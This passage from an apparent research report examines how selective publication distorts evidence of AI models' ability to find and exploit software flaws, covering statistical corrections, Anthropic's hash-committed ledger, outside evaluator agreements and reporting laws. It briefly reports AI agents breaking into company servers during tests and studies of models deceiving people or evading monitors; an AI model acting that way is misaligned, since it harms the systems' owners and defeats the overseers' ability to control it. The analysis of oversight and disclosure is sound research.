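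### Selection models

Selection models describe the filter between results and publication directly. Larry Hedges developed an influential version in 1992, and Andrews and Kasy extended the approach. In their model, a study with true effect θ produces an estimate x with standard error σ, and its chance of publication p depends on the test statistic z = x/σ. The published estimates then follow the distribution

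f(x | θ, published) = p(z) f(x | θ) / E[p(z) | θ]

In the simplest version, p has one value for significant results and another for the rest. Analysts can estimate only the ratio of the two, because halving both would leave the published results looking the same.

One way to estimate this ratio is to use replications. Suppose researchers repeat a set of published studies, each at its original sample size, and find 90 cases where only the original was significant and 9 where only the replication was. Without selection, the two outcomes would be equally common, so significant results must have been about ten times as likely to be published. Andrews and Kasy estimated a ratio of more than 30 from real replications in experimental economics and psychology.

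The other way compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selection, the results of the imprecise studies should follow the same distribution as those of the precise studies, but with more noise. This again assumes that precision is unrelated to the true effect, so it fails for hacking tests for the same reason that PET-PEESE does.

The replication approach could work for AI models if independent testers reran every test for which developers published a score. If developers tend to publish lucky runs, the published scores would be higher than the rerun scores more often than they were lower. The testers would need the same version of the model and would have to publish every rerun. Andrews and Kasy warn that the method can fail if replications are published only when they debunk the original. Most of the tests after the Mythos Preview launch don't qualify, because AISLE and Vidoc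 Security tried to reproduce Anthropic's finds with other models.

Another obstacle is that trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE are usually used to remove an excess of favourable results. Some of the strongest hacking results are under embargo, so these corrections could lower an estimate that is already too low. A selection model can allow for strong results being withheld. Andrews and Kasy found signs that a collection of studies on deworming children favoured results with no significant effect, though their estimate was too uncertain to rule out that there was no selection. But a model in which both failures and the best successes tend to stay hidden needs many more results than developers have published.

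### Where benchmark scores come closer

Benchmark scores have a stated number of tasks or attempts, so we can calculate their standard errors. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of browser flaws. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. The standard error of the 12% is about 1.6 percentage points if the attempts were independent, and larger if many involved the same few flaws, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

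Analysts can allow for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, though the scores still don't measure one effect. Lbath and colleagues pooled 104 scores from twelve security benchmarks. They fitted a shared rate of progress, a separate starting level for each benchmark, and a single delay for open-weight models. They estimated this delay at 7.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.0.

The pool is selective by design, because it contains only scores that set a new record among open-weight or closed models. But the delay is a comparison, and a bias that raises both groups' scores equally cancels out of it. If only the closed models' scores are too high, by d points, then

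error in the delay = d / (points gained per month)

If scores rise by three points a month, an excess of six points would make the delay look two months too long. The UK institute and Epoch AI estimate the delay at 4 to 7 months, which suggests that any such error is moderate. We should therefore trust comparisons between models more than the scores themselves, as long as the developers select their results in similar ways.

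### How the corrections perform in psychology

These methods have a mixed record even in the fields they came from. In 2019, Carter and colleagues compared them on simulated studies and found that none consistently did best. Analysts now often use several at once, but Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) points out that the results often conflict and leave the reader with no clear conclusion. The post recommends checking the assumptions behind each method, which for vendor announcements would rule out every method described so far.

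In 2020, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects, which average the published studies, with large replications of the same effects by many laboratories. The laboratories planned the replications in advance and reported the results whatever they were. The effects in the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large as those in the replications.

Kvarven and colleagues then applied trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model to the published studies. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, report that none of the three brought the averages meaningfully closer to the replication results. They suggest that each method has to estimate the severity of selection from the same studies it is meant to correct, and that there are often too few of them.

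The corrections may also have failed because selection caused only part of the gap. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) recalculated 13 of the 15 averages after discarding every significant result in the expected direction. This corrects for the worst case, in which journals are infinitely more likely to publish favourable results than others. The mean effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but eight of the 13 recalculated averages were still larger than the replication results.

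This conclusion assumes that journals didn't choose among the remaining studies by the size of their results. If that is true, something else must explain part of the gap. Lewis and colleagues suggest that individual researchers adapt their materials to their own participants, while large replications usually use the same materials everywhere.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave different results from those of Heldt and colleagues. A correction for selective reporting can't remove the part of such a difference that comes from using different targets and scoring.

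### Assuming a degree of selection

Li and colleagues assume that favourable results are a certain number of times more likely to be published than other results, and give the other results correspondingly more weight. They assume this number instead of estimating it from the studies they are correcting. In simulations and in two large replications of infant studies, this correction made the forecasts' margins of error more realistic, though sometimes still too narrow.

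The same idea works for success rates. If the public record contains S successes and F failures, and a success is η times as likely to be published as a failure, then

corrected success rate = S / (S + ηF)

Suppose developers have published 30 successful attempts and 10 failures, an apparent success rate of 75%. If successes were three times as likely as failures to be published, the true rate is 50%. If they were ten times as likely, it is 23%. Readers who disagree about the true rate can then see how much selection each is assuming.

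Psychologists can choose η using evidence from many earlier meta-analyses. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI hacking tests, so readers have to try a range of values. The range should include values below one, because developers may withhold their strongest results for security reasons.

The formula is useless when no failures are published, because it then gives 100% whatever the value of η. Reported failures, such as Anthropic's unsuccessful attempts at a remote attack on the Linux kernel, are therefore especially valuable.

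### Worst-case bounds on the May projection

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing data without assuming anything about why they are missing. The analyst gives every missing item the lowest possible value, then the highest, and reports both totals.

This suits the May 2026 projection that Anthropic made from the 6,202 findings Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of them at that severity and had yet to check 4,450. At one extreme, none of the unchecked findings is a severe flaw. At the other, all of them are:

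lowest total = 1,094 + 0 = 1,094

highest total = 1,094 + 4,450 = 5,544

Anthropic's figure of nearly 3,900 is within this range, but so are 2,000 and 5,000. The range is as wide as the number of unchecked findings, no matter how impressive the results are among the checked ones.

The same calculation applies to the November true positive rate of 94.2%, which covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms had reviewed. They judged 6,009 of those valid and had not reviewed the other 31,590. Without further assumptions, the share of all 37,966 candidates that would pass review could be anything from 16% to 99%.

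Modest assumptions about the unchecked findings narrow the May range considerably:

| Assumed confirmation rate among the 4,450 | Severe flaws in total |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1,094–5,544 |
| Within 20 percentage points of the checked findings' 62.4% | 2,983–4,763 |
| No higher than among the checked findings | 1,094–3,873 |
| No higher, but at least half as high | 2,483–3,873 |

Anthropic usually puts severe findings first, so the third assumption is plausible but not certain. If it holds, the company's projection is an upper limit on the total, not a central estimate. The last row also requires a judgement about how much worse the unchecked findings could be. A reader who thinks their rate could be below half would need a lower minimum.

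A small random sample would give a better estimate than any of these assumptions. Suppose Anthropic had drawn 200 of the 4,450 at random and reviewers had confirmed half of the sample. The estimated total would be 1,094 + 2,225, or 3,319, with a margin of error of about 300. Survey researchers do something similar when they follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer.

The bounds account for missing verdicts but not for wrong ones, and maintainers have tended to rate severity lower than the firms have. The bounds also apply to the number of findings, some of which may describe the same flaw. If a tenth of the 1,094 confirmed findings were repeats, the minimum number of separate flaws would be about 985.

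### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

None of these methods can show how many flaws a model missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, capture-recapture, also works for software if two finders search the same code separately.

Suppose one finder reports 60 flaws, another reports 50, and 15 appear on both lists. The second finder found 15 of the first finder's 60 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the code, its 50 finds imply a total of 200:

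total ≈ 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

Together the finders have reported 95 separate flaws, so about 105 of the estimated 200 remain. A standard approximation gives roughly 130 to 260 as the 95% interval for the total. The first finder found 15 of the second finder's 50 flaws, so it probably finds about 30% of all flaws.

This calculation assumes that the flaws one finder catches are no easier for the other to catch than any other flaw. That is unlikely, because some bugs are easy for everyone. The following invented program contains 400 flaws:

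| | Flaws | First finder | Second finder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 40 | 35 | 14 |
| Hard | 300 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 50 | 15 |

The finders don't influence each other. The second finds 35% of the easy flaws, whether or not the first has found them, and 5% of the hard ones. Yet their totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 200, half the true number. In general, if p and q are the chances that the first and second finders catch a given flaw, and p̄ and q̄ are the averages of those chances, then

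estimated total ≈ true total / (1 + Cov(p, q) / (p̄ q̄))

The estimate is too low when both finders tend to catch the same flaws, because the covariance is then positive. Two language models trained on much the same public code may overlap even more in the flaws they catch than two people do.

Applying the formula to easy and hard flaws separately would give the right answer here, 100 easy flaws plus 300 hard ones. However, the 300 depends on a single hard flaw that both finders caught. With two such flaws, the estimate for hard flaws would have been 150. In practice, analysts would also need a way to tell easy flaws from hard ones without using the finders' results.

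The estimate can also be too high if the maintainers fix the first finder's flaws before the second finder starts, because the second can't find them again and the overlap shrinks. Curl would be a good place to try the method, since several AI systems have searched it and its maintainers see the reports. But most of those searches took place at different times, with fixes in between, so a proper test would give both finders the same frozen version of the code and keep each one's complete list of flaws.

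The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger don't provide the overlap this method requires, because they are overlaps among Anthropic's own findings, which the ledger doesn't divide into two separate searches. Even if it did, a developer's repeated searches are likely to share blind spots. A scanner that reported the same ten flaws on two runs would give an estimate of 10 × 10 / 10, or ten flaws in total, even if the program contained a thousand.

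Anthropic also uses "duplicate" as a verdict on its public finding cards, meaning that the issue was already known or that someone had reported it separately. Those cases are closer to real recaptures, but the cards appear only after the disclosure window closes, and we would still need the other finders' complete lists.

### How often separate finders hit the same flaw

The best-known estimate of rediscovery predates language models. A 2017 RAND study, which Lbath and colleagues cite, estimated that others find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is

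1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

If AI tools made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance would be about 13%.

RAND's 5.7% figure may be too low for ordinary vulnerabilities. People who keep zero-days private have a reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas AI developers search popular open-source projects that many other people are also searching. For the same reason, we can't use the figure in a capture-recapture estimate of how many flaws remain in those projects.

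Collisions now happen within weeks. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, within six weeks of each other. Lbath and colleagues add that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. We can't estimate a new collision rate from one notable case, but maintainers could estimate one by taking all the flaws reported to them in a given month, including those with no second finder, and counting how many someone else also reported before the fix was released.

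### Grading evidence and leaving out developers' reports

Lbath and colleagues take another approach, sorting claims into three grades by who can confirm them. E1 results are reported only by the system's builder, E2 results include details that others can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 results have independent confirmation. They rely on a small sample only when other evidence supports it, but they can rely on a report with hundreds of results and a stated denominator without that support.

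The grades cover four tasks: finding flaws, proving that they are real, patching them and checking the patches. Each task is considered at four levels of access, from systems used only inside the company that built them to models anyone can download, which gives 16 combinations. In 14 of them, direct evidence from real software shows an AI system completing the task on a given target without human help.

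When Lbath and colleagues excluded results that only the developer had reported, the number fell from 14 to 13. The date when a system first found and proved flaws without help moved from June to August 2025. The June result came from XBOW, whose staff had reviewed the reports before submission. The evidence for checking patches changed more, because most of it came from developers. The date when systems inside AI companies first reached the same level moved from October 2025 to September 2026.

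This supports the claim that AI systems can do these things, since one well-documented case is enough to establish it. It is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because independent confirmation removes false claims but doesn't add the unpublished failures. The survey also rates a system's correctness by the share of its delivered results that hold up, which leaves out the flaws it missed and the cost of the search.

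The re-analysis is also less independent of developers than it may appear. Lbath and colleagues give their highest grade to Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws in heavily audited code, because outside firms confirmed the findings. But every source they list for that result comes from Anthropic, which chose what the firms reviewed and published their verdicts. Excluding these sources too would lower the best result among restricted systems from expert accuracy on audited code to expert accuracy on code in general. An academic system for Android apps reached that lower level in August 2025, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed.

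The grades also involve judgement. Claude models did much of the reading and scoring, including of Anthropic's own reports. In a first check, two authors scored 16 recent combinations and agreed with the models on ten. They then tightened the rules, had the models rescore everything, and checked every result in the final version against its sources. They agreed with 90% of the ratings for the results they kept.

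Of all these methods, only worst-case bounds, an assumed degree of selection and evidence grading work on what is already public:

| Method | What it requires | Use for evidence on AI hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Trim-and-fill | Many estimates of one effect, with no cause of asymmetry except selection | None for announcements, and misleading for raw success rates |
| PET-PEESE | Precision unrelated to the true effect | Misleading, because harder tests get fewer runs |
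| p-curve | Significant results with an equal chance of publication | None |
| Selection model | Many comparable estimates, or replications published whatever they show | Possible for benchmark scores if independent testers rerun all of them |
| Assumed degree of selection | Some published failures | Good for showing how far a success rate could fall |
| Worst-case bounds | The number of unchecked findings | Reliable for missing verdicts, but wide |
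| Random follow-up sample | Access to the unchecked findings | The best correction for the May projection, but only Anthropic can arrange it |
| Capture-recapture | Complete lists from two separate searches of the same code | Promising for estimating missed flaws, though usually too low |
| Evidence grading | Knowing who confirmed each result | Good for whether something has happened, poor for how often |

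## Disclosure practices and laws now in force

The best corrections for selective reporting use facts that only the people who ran the search know, such as how many findings they never checked. Some companies voluntarily publish some of these facts, and several governments now require reports of certain flaws and incidents.

### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check that the company didn't rewrite a finding after committing to it. Anthropic handles a typical entry in five steps:

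1. It writes the details into a text file with a fixed layout. They include the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 512 bits, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
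3. It publishes the hash in the ledger.
4. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the discovery date and the severity ratings.
5. When the disclosure window closes, it releases the file. Anyone can run the formula on it and compare the result with the published hash.

The file contains a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw, not the program itself. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove which program it had without giving the program to everyone who downloads the file.

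If a file matches its published hash, nobody has altered it since the hash appeared, so a company can't quietly change a severity rating after seeing the maintainer's. If an outside firm revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the original.

The dates are weaker evidence because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and this date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Settling who found a flaw first would require an archived copy of the ledger.

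A commitment also can't show that Anthropic committed all its findings, and the ledger has entries for only about a fifth of the candidates. A developer could check 1,000 candidates, commit only the 100 it was sure of, and have a perfect record when it published the files. The file's listed contents don't include which model found the flaw, how many runs it took or what they cost, and a project where the model found nothing has no entry. We therefore couldn't calculate the model's success per dollar even if every hash matched its file.

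Anthropic never removes a hash, so an embarrassing entry can't disappear. But if the company withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn", and can't tell whether the finding was withdrawn because it was a false alarm or because its description was edited.

The ledger lets outsiders check whether Anthropic meets its own deadlines. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity found ten entries that were still sealed past the 90-day limit and 168 more due within a month. The FreeBSD flaw from the April launch was missing at that point, though the dashboard now lists it.

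### Deadlines and early notice

Anthropic's 90-day deadline applies to flaws it reports before 1 January 2027. For later reports, Anthropic will aim to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out, if sooner. It may grant extensions, and it will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

Shorter deadlines matter most when discovery is growing quickly. If the number of reports doubles every D days, the share of all reports so far that are less than L days old is

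1 − 2^(−L/D)

If the number of reports doubles every 120 days, a 90-day embargo on every report would hide 41% of them at any moment, and a 30-day embargo would hide 16%. The shorter embargo should therefore considerably reduce the lag in the public record, but it doesn't affect findings that Anthropic hasn't yet reported.

Google's Project Zero tells the public much sooner that it has reported a vulnerability. Willis (2025), writing for the team, announced a trial in which it names the vendor, the product, the reporting date and the deadline within about a week of the report, but withholds the technical details until later. The same policy covers Big Sleep, which has its own public tracker. According to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*, Google withheld the details when it announced Big Sleep's first twenty finds, in programs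 that included FFmpeg and ImageMagick.

Early notice lets readers calculate a fix rate that includes slow cases. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports from that year, of which 57 were closed, 44 were open and within their deadline, and six were overdue. Of the 46 reports that were at least 90 days old, vendors had closed 37 (80%) in time and three late. The list doesn't show which products the team searched without success, how long it spent, or whether AI found the flaws.

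Willis argued that early notice wouldn't help attackers because it gives them no technical details. This argument is weaker now than in July 2025. Tests of older models on the Mythos Preview flaws showed how much it helps to know which code to examine, and the November list included 25 open reports about Apple's image codecs. But attackers already knew that image-handling code was a good target, so they probably learn little from the list.

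OpenAI promises much less. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no strict timeline, and the company usually publishes a flaw only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It can publish without consent in some cases, for example if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. A security engineer reviews every automated finding before OpenAI reports it, which should reduce false alarms. The public record still depends on which vendors agree to publication, and they may be least willing when a flaw is embarrassing or hard to fix.

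OpenAI, however, has disclosed how much code one of its tools scanned as well as how many flaws it reported. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical finding per 1,500 commits. We can't turn this rate into a measure of capability without knowing the cost, the number of false alarms and how many flaws the tool missed.

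The security firm Trail of Bits includes rejected reports in the total on its dashboard. At one point it showed 2,036 reports: 466 with a merged fix, 213 with a fix awaiting approval, and 1,357 labelled "reported + confirmed". These add up to the total, so the last group must also include unconfirmed flaws, and probably rejected reports. Readers can therefore calculate what share of the reports led to a fix, but not what share described real flaws.

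### Who controls an outside evaluator's findings

Outside evaluators can see failures that a company would leave out of an announcement, but they can tell the public only what the company lets them see and publish.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute publish results under their own names, but developers give them early access voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its own agreements as voluntary. A developer can also affect the results by choosing which version of a model to supply, and the UK institute's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version. Neither body has to publish every test, so outsiders can't tell how many results they haven't seen. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, concluded that most evaluations still relied mainly on developers' own reporting.

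In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

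OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their publication terms in some detail:

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR, in a November review of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
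| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The right to describe redactions is valuable because a reader who knows that the company removed important evidence can be less confident in the conclusion, even without knowing whether the evidence supported it. Published reviews can also include conclusions unfavourable to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

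The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is the most serious restriction for anyone tracking capability. If a developer hasn't released its strongest models, published assessments will lag behind what its models can do, even if the assessors are honest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

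Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Critics compared these terms with a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot doesn't fulfil the promise.

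None of these projects is designed to measure hacking ability. METR's November review concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and the OpenAI assessments mostly concern whether models deceive people or evade oversight. However, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR sample records from its largest reinforcement learning run and look for misbehaviour that existing monitors missed. If METR publishes how many records it searched, readers could calculate how often a model attempts something like the break-ins that several developers disclosed in 2026.

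### Reporting duties in law

Laws can compel companies to report events they would prefer to keep quiet, but most of those reports go to governments.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product makers, to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A flaw under attack, or a severe security incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Notices to affected users, and trend reports |
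| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Nothing automatically |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | A safety incident | 72 hours | A yearly report by a state office |
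| US CIRCIA, once its final rule applies | Critical-infrastructure organisations, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | Anonymised summaries |
| China's 2021 rule | Makers of network products, to the industry ministry | Any flaw in their own products | Two days | Notices to affected users |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker must report once it has reliable evidence that attackers are using a flaw in its product, no matter who found the flaw. This should reduce how many known attacks companies keep quiet. The duty doesn't cover attacks they haven't noticed or flaws that nobody has attacked, so a Glasswing partner could find and patch 1,000 flaws without reporting any of them under it.

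From 11 December 2027, when the act's main requirements apply, makers will have to publish information about the flaws they fix. Public counts of flaws may then jump for a reason unrelated to AI, as Linux's count did when the project began issuing its own records. Anyone using those counts to track AI will have to separate its effect from that of the new requirement.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for developers adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. Because failed attacks cause no such harm, they needn't be reported, and the reports can't show how often attacks succeed.

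The act may not cover incidents during testing. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer that accidentally connected a sealed test to the internet could argue that the exemption still applies, but a regulator could argue that it doesn't.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a high threshold for critical safety incidents. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a company's servers during a test but hurt nobody, the break-in would probably not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in this way. The state's yearly summary could therefore list no incidents in a year with several such break-ins.

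SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York's law will impose similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

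The US Congress passed CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022, but it doesn't require organisations to report incidents until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. It estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Their reports would be a much better sample of attacks than the cases that AI companies choose to describe. IAPS wants the government to use the reports to track AI's effect on attacks. This will be hard because victims seldom know which tools an attacker used, and because the reports would cover substantial incidents and leave out the many attempts that fail.

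China's rule covers the widest set of flaws in the table, since makers must report a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. It also forbids people from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. IAPS describes a process in which the state may pass a flaw to the developer or keep it for offensive use. The government could therefore have a fairly complete count of the flaws that Chinese companies find with AI, while the public sees only those the companies later publish.

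This affects studies that use Chinese companies as a comparison group. If they publish a constant share r of their flaws, growth in the published count is still correct, because r cancels:

(r × flaws after) / (r × flaws before) = flaws after / flaws before

The comparison fails if r changes. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened disclosure when Mythos Preview launched and found none. Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the share published by independent issuers stayed the same.

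### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. By mid-October, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

An auditor with access to complete records could confirm that a company's announcement included its failed runs, but this would help the public only if the auditor were allowed to say so publicly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Those assessors work under the publication limits described above.

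### Does any rule require the denominator?

None of these laws requires a company to publish how many programs it searched for flaws, how many searches found nothing, or what the searches cost. Companies normally report in response to a flaw or an incident. Even if every company complied, we would have a better count of these events but couldn't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts.

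The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring unselected evidence. Developers that sign it must give the AI Office the results of their risk evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents a developer from submitting only its best or safest examples. But if a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, there is still about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that five random samples include no success. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

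Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents and evaluating models itself. It could use these powers to request records of a developer's failed runs and costs, but the act's confidentiality rules would limit what it could publish. Records of tests on a model also wouldn't include the searches that Glasswing partners ran on their own software.

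## A disclosure system that would allow unbiased tracking

Medicine also lacked a full public list of what researchers had tried until journals, and later legislators, required researchers to register their trials in advance. The good and bad results of that change are the best guide to what a similar system for AI hacking would need.

### What advance registration achieved

Antidepressants provide the clearest measurement of the original problem. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, so the agency's files contain the failures too. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared these files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 drugs:

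| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in the journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved from 2008 to 2013, when trial registration was becoming normal. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. But the effect in the FDA's files was 0.24, so the journals still overstated it by about a fifth.

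Registration also makes researchers name their main outcome before they know which one will look best. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. In 12 of the later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly, so researchers might have reported a success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterward.

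Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other changes around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, and researchers may have had fewer good treatments to test. Most of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so they probably registered partway through.

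Some psychology journals go further and offer registered reports, in which the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a developer's launch post resembles the ordinary papers, because the developer decides what to publish after seeing what the model did.

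### Why researchers registered, and why many didn't report

Researchers registered their clinical trials because journals refused to publish unregistered ones. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial starting after 1 July 2005 only if it had been registered by the time the first patient enrolled. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that the largest registry held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect. By April 2007 it had more than 40,000.

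Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that companies left the main outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 records they added in those months. Journals also didn't always enforce the registration rule. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed from 2014 to 2017. Of these, 698 were registered in advance and 750 led to journal articles, so journals published at least 52 trials that weren't registered in advance.

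A 2007 US law also requires many trials to post their results within a year of completion. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) checked all 4,209 trials that were publicly identifiable as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government did worst, posting results on time for 31% of the trials it sponsored.

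The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that it had enforced the law. Enforcement has changed little since. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) found no fines in the previous five years. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

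Outsiders have done some of the policing instead. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) called for audits and for holding individuals accountable. The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* now lists overdue trials by sponsor. It can do so only because the register shows which results are missing.

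Journals can't enforce disclosure of AI hacking results by refusing to publish, because developers publish on their own websites. No regulator receives every result before a product goes on sale. Some outside auditing exists, but it is limited. Garrity could count the overdue entries in Anthropic's ledger, but not the searches that never produced an entry.

Other organisations could take over part of the journals' role. For example, Epoch AI could leave unregistered scores out of its index, and governments could buy only from developers that register. Neither would have as much power over AI companies as journals have over researchers, who need to publish to advance their careers. AI companies' sales don't depend on an index.

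### Registering searches before they start

Lbath and colleagues recommend that anyone finding flaws with AI publish how many targets and reports each result comes from, and that vulnerability records name the tool that found the flaw. They label both ideas as deductions that have not been tested against the data. The rest of the system described here is inferred from the evidence on trials and the gaps in the Glasswing record, and nobody has tried the whole system.

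The first part is a register of search campaigns, meaning sets of scans that a developer runs for one purpose. Before starting, the developer would file:

- the programs and versions it will search, or the rule for choosing them
- the model version and the agent software
- the budget for each target, in tokens and at list prices
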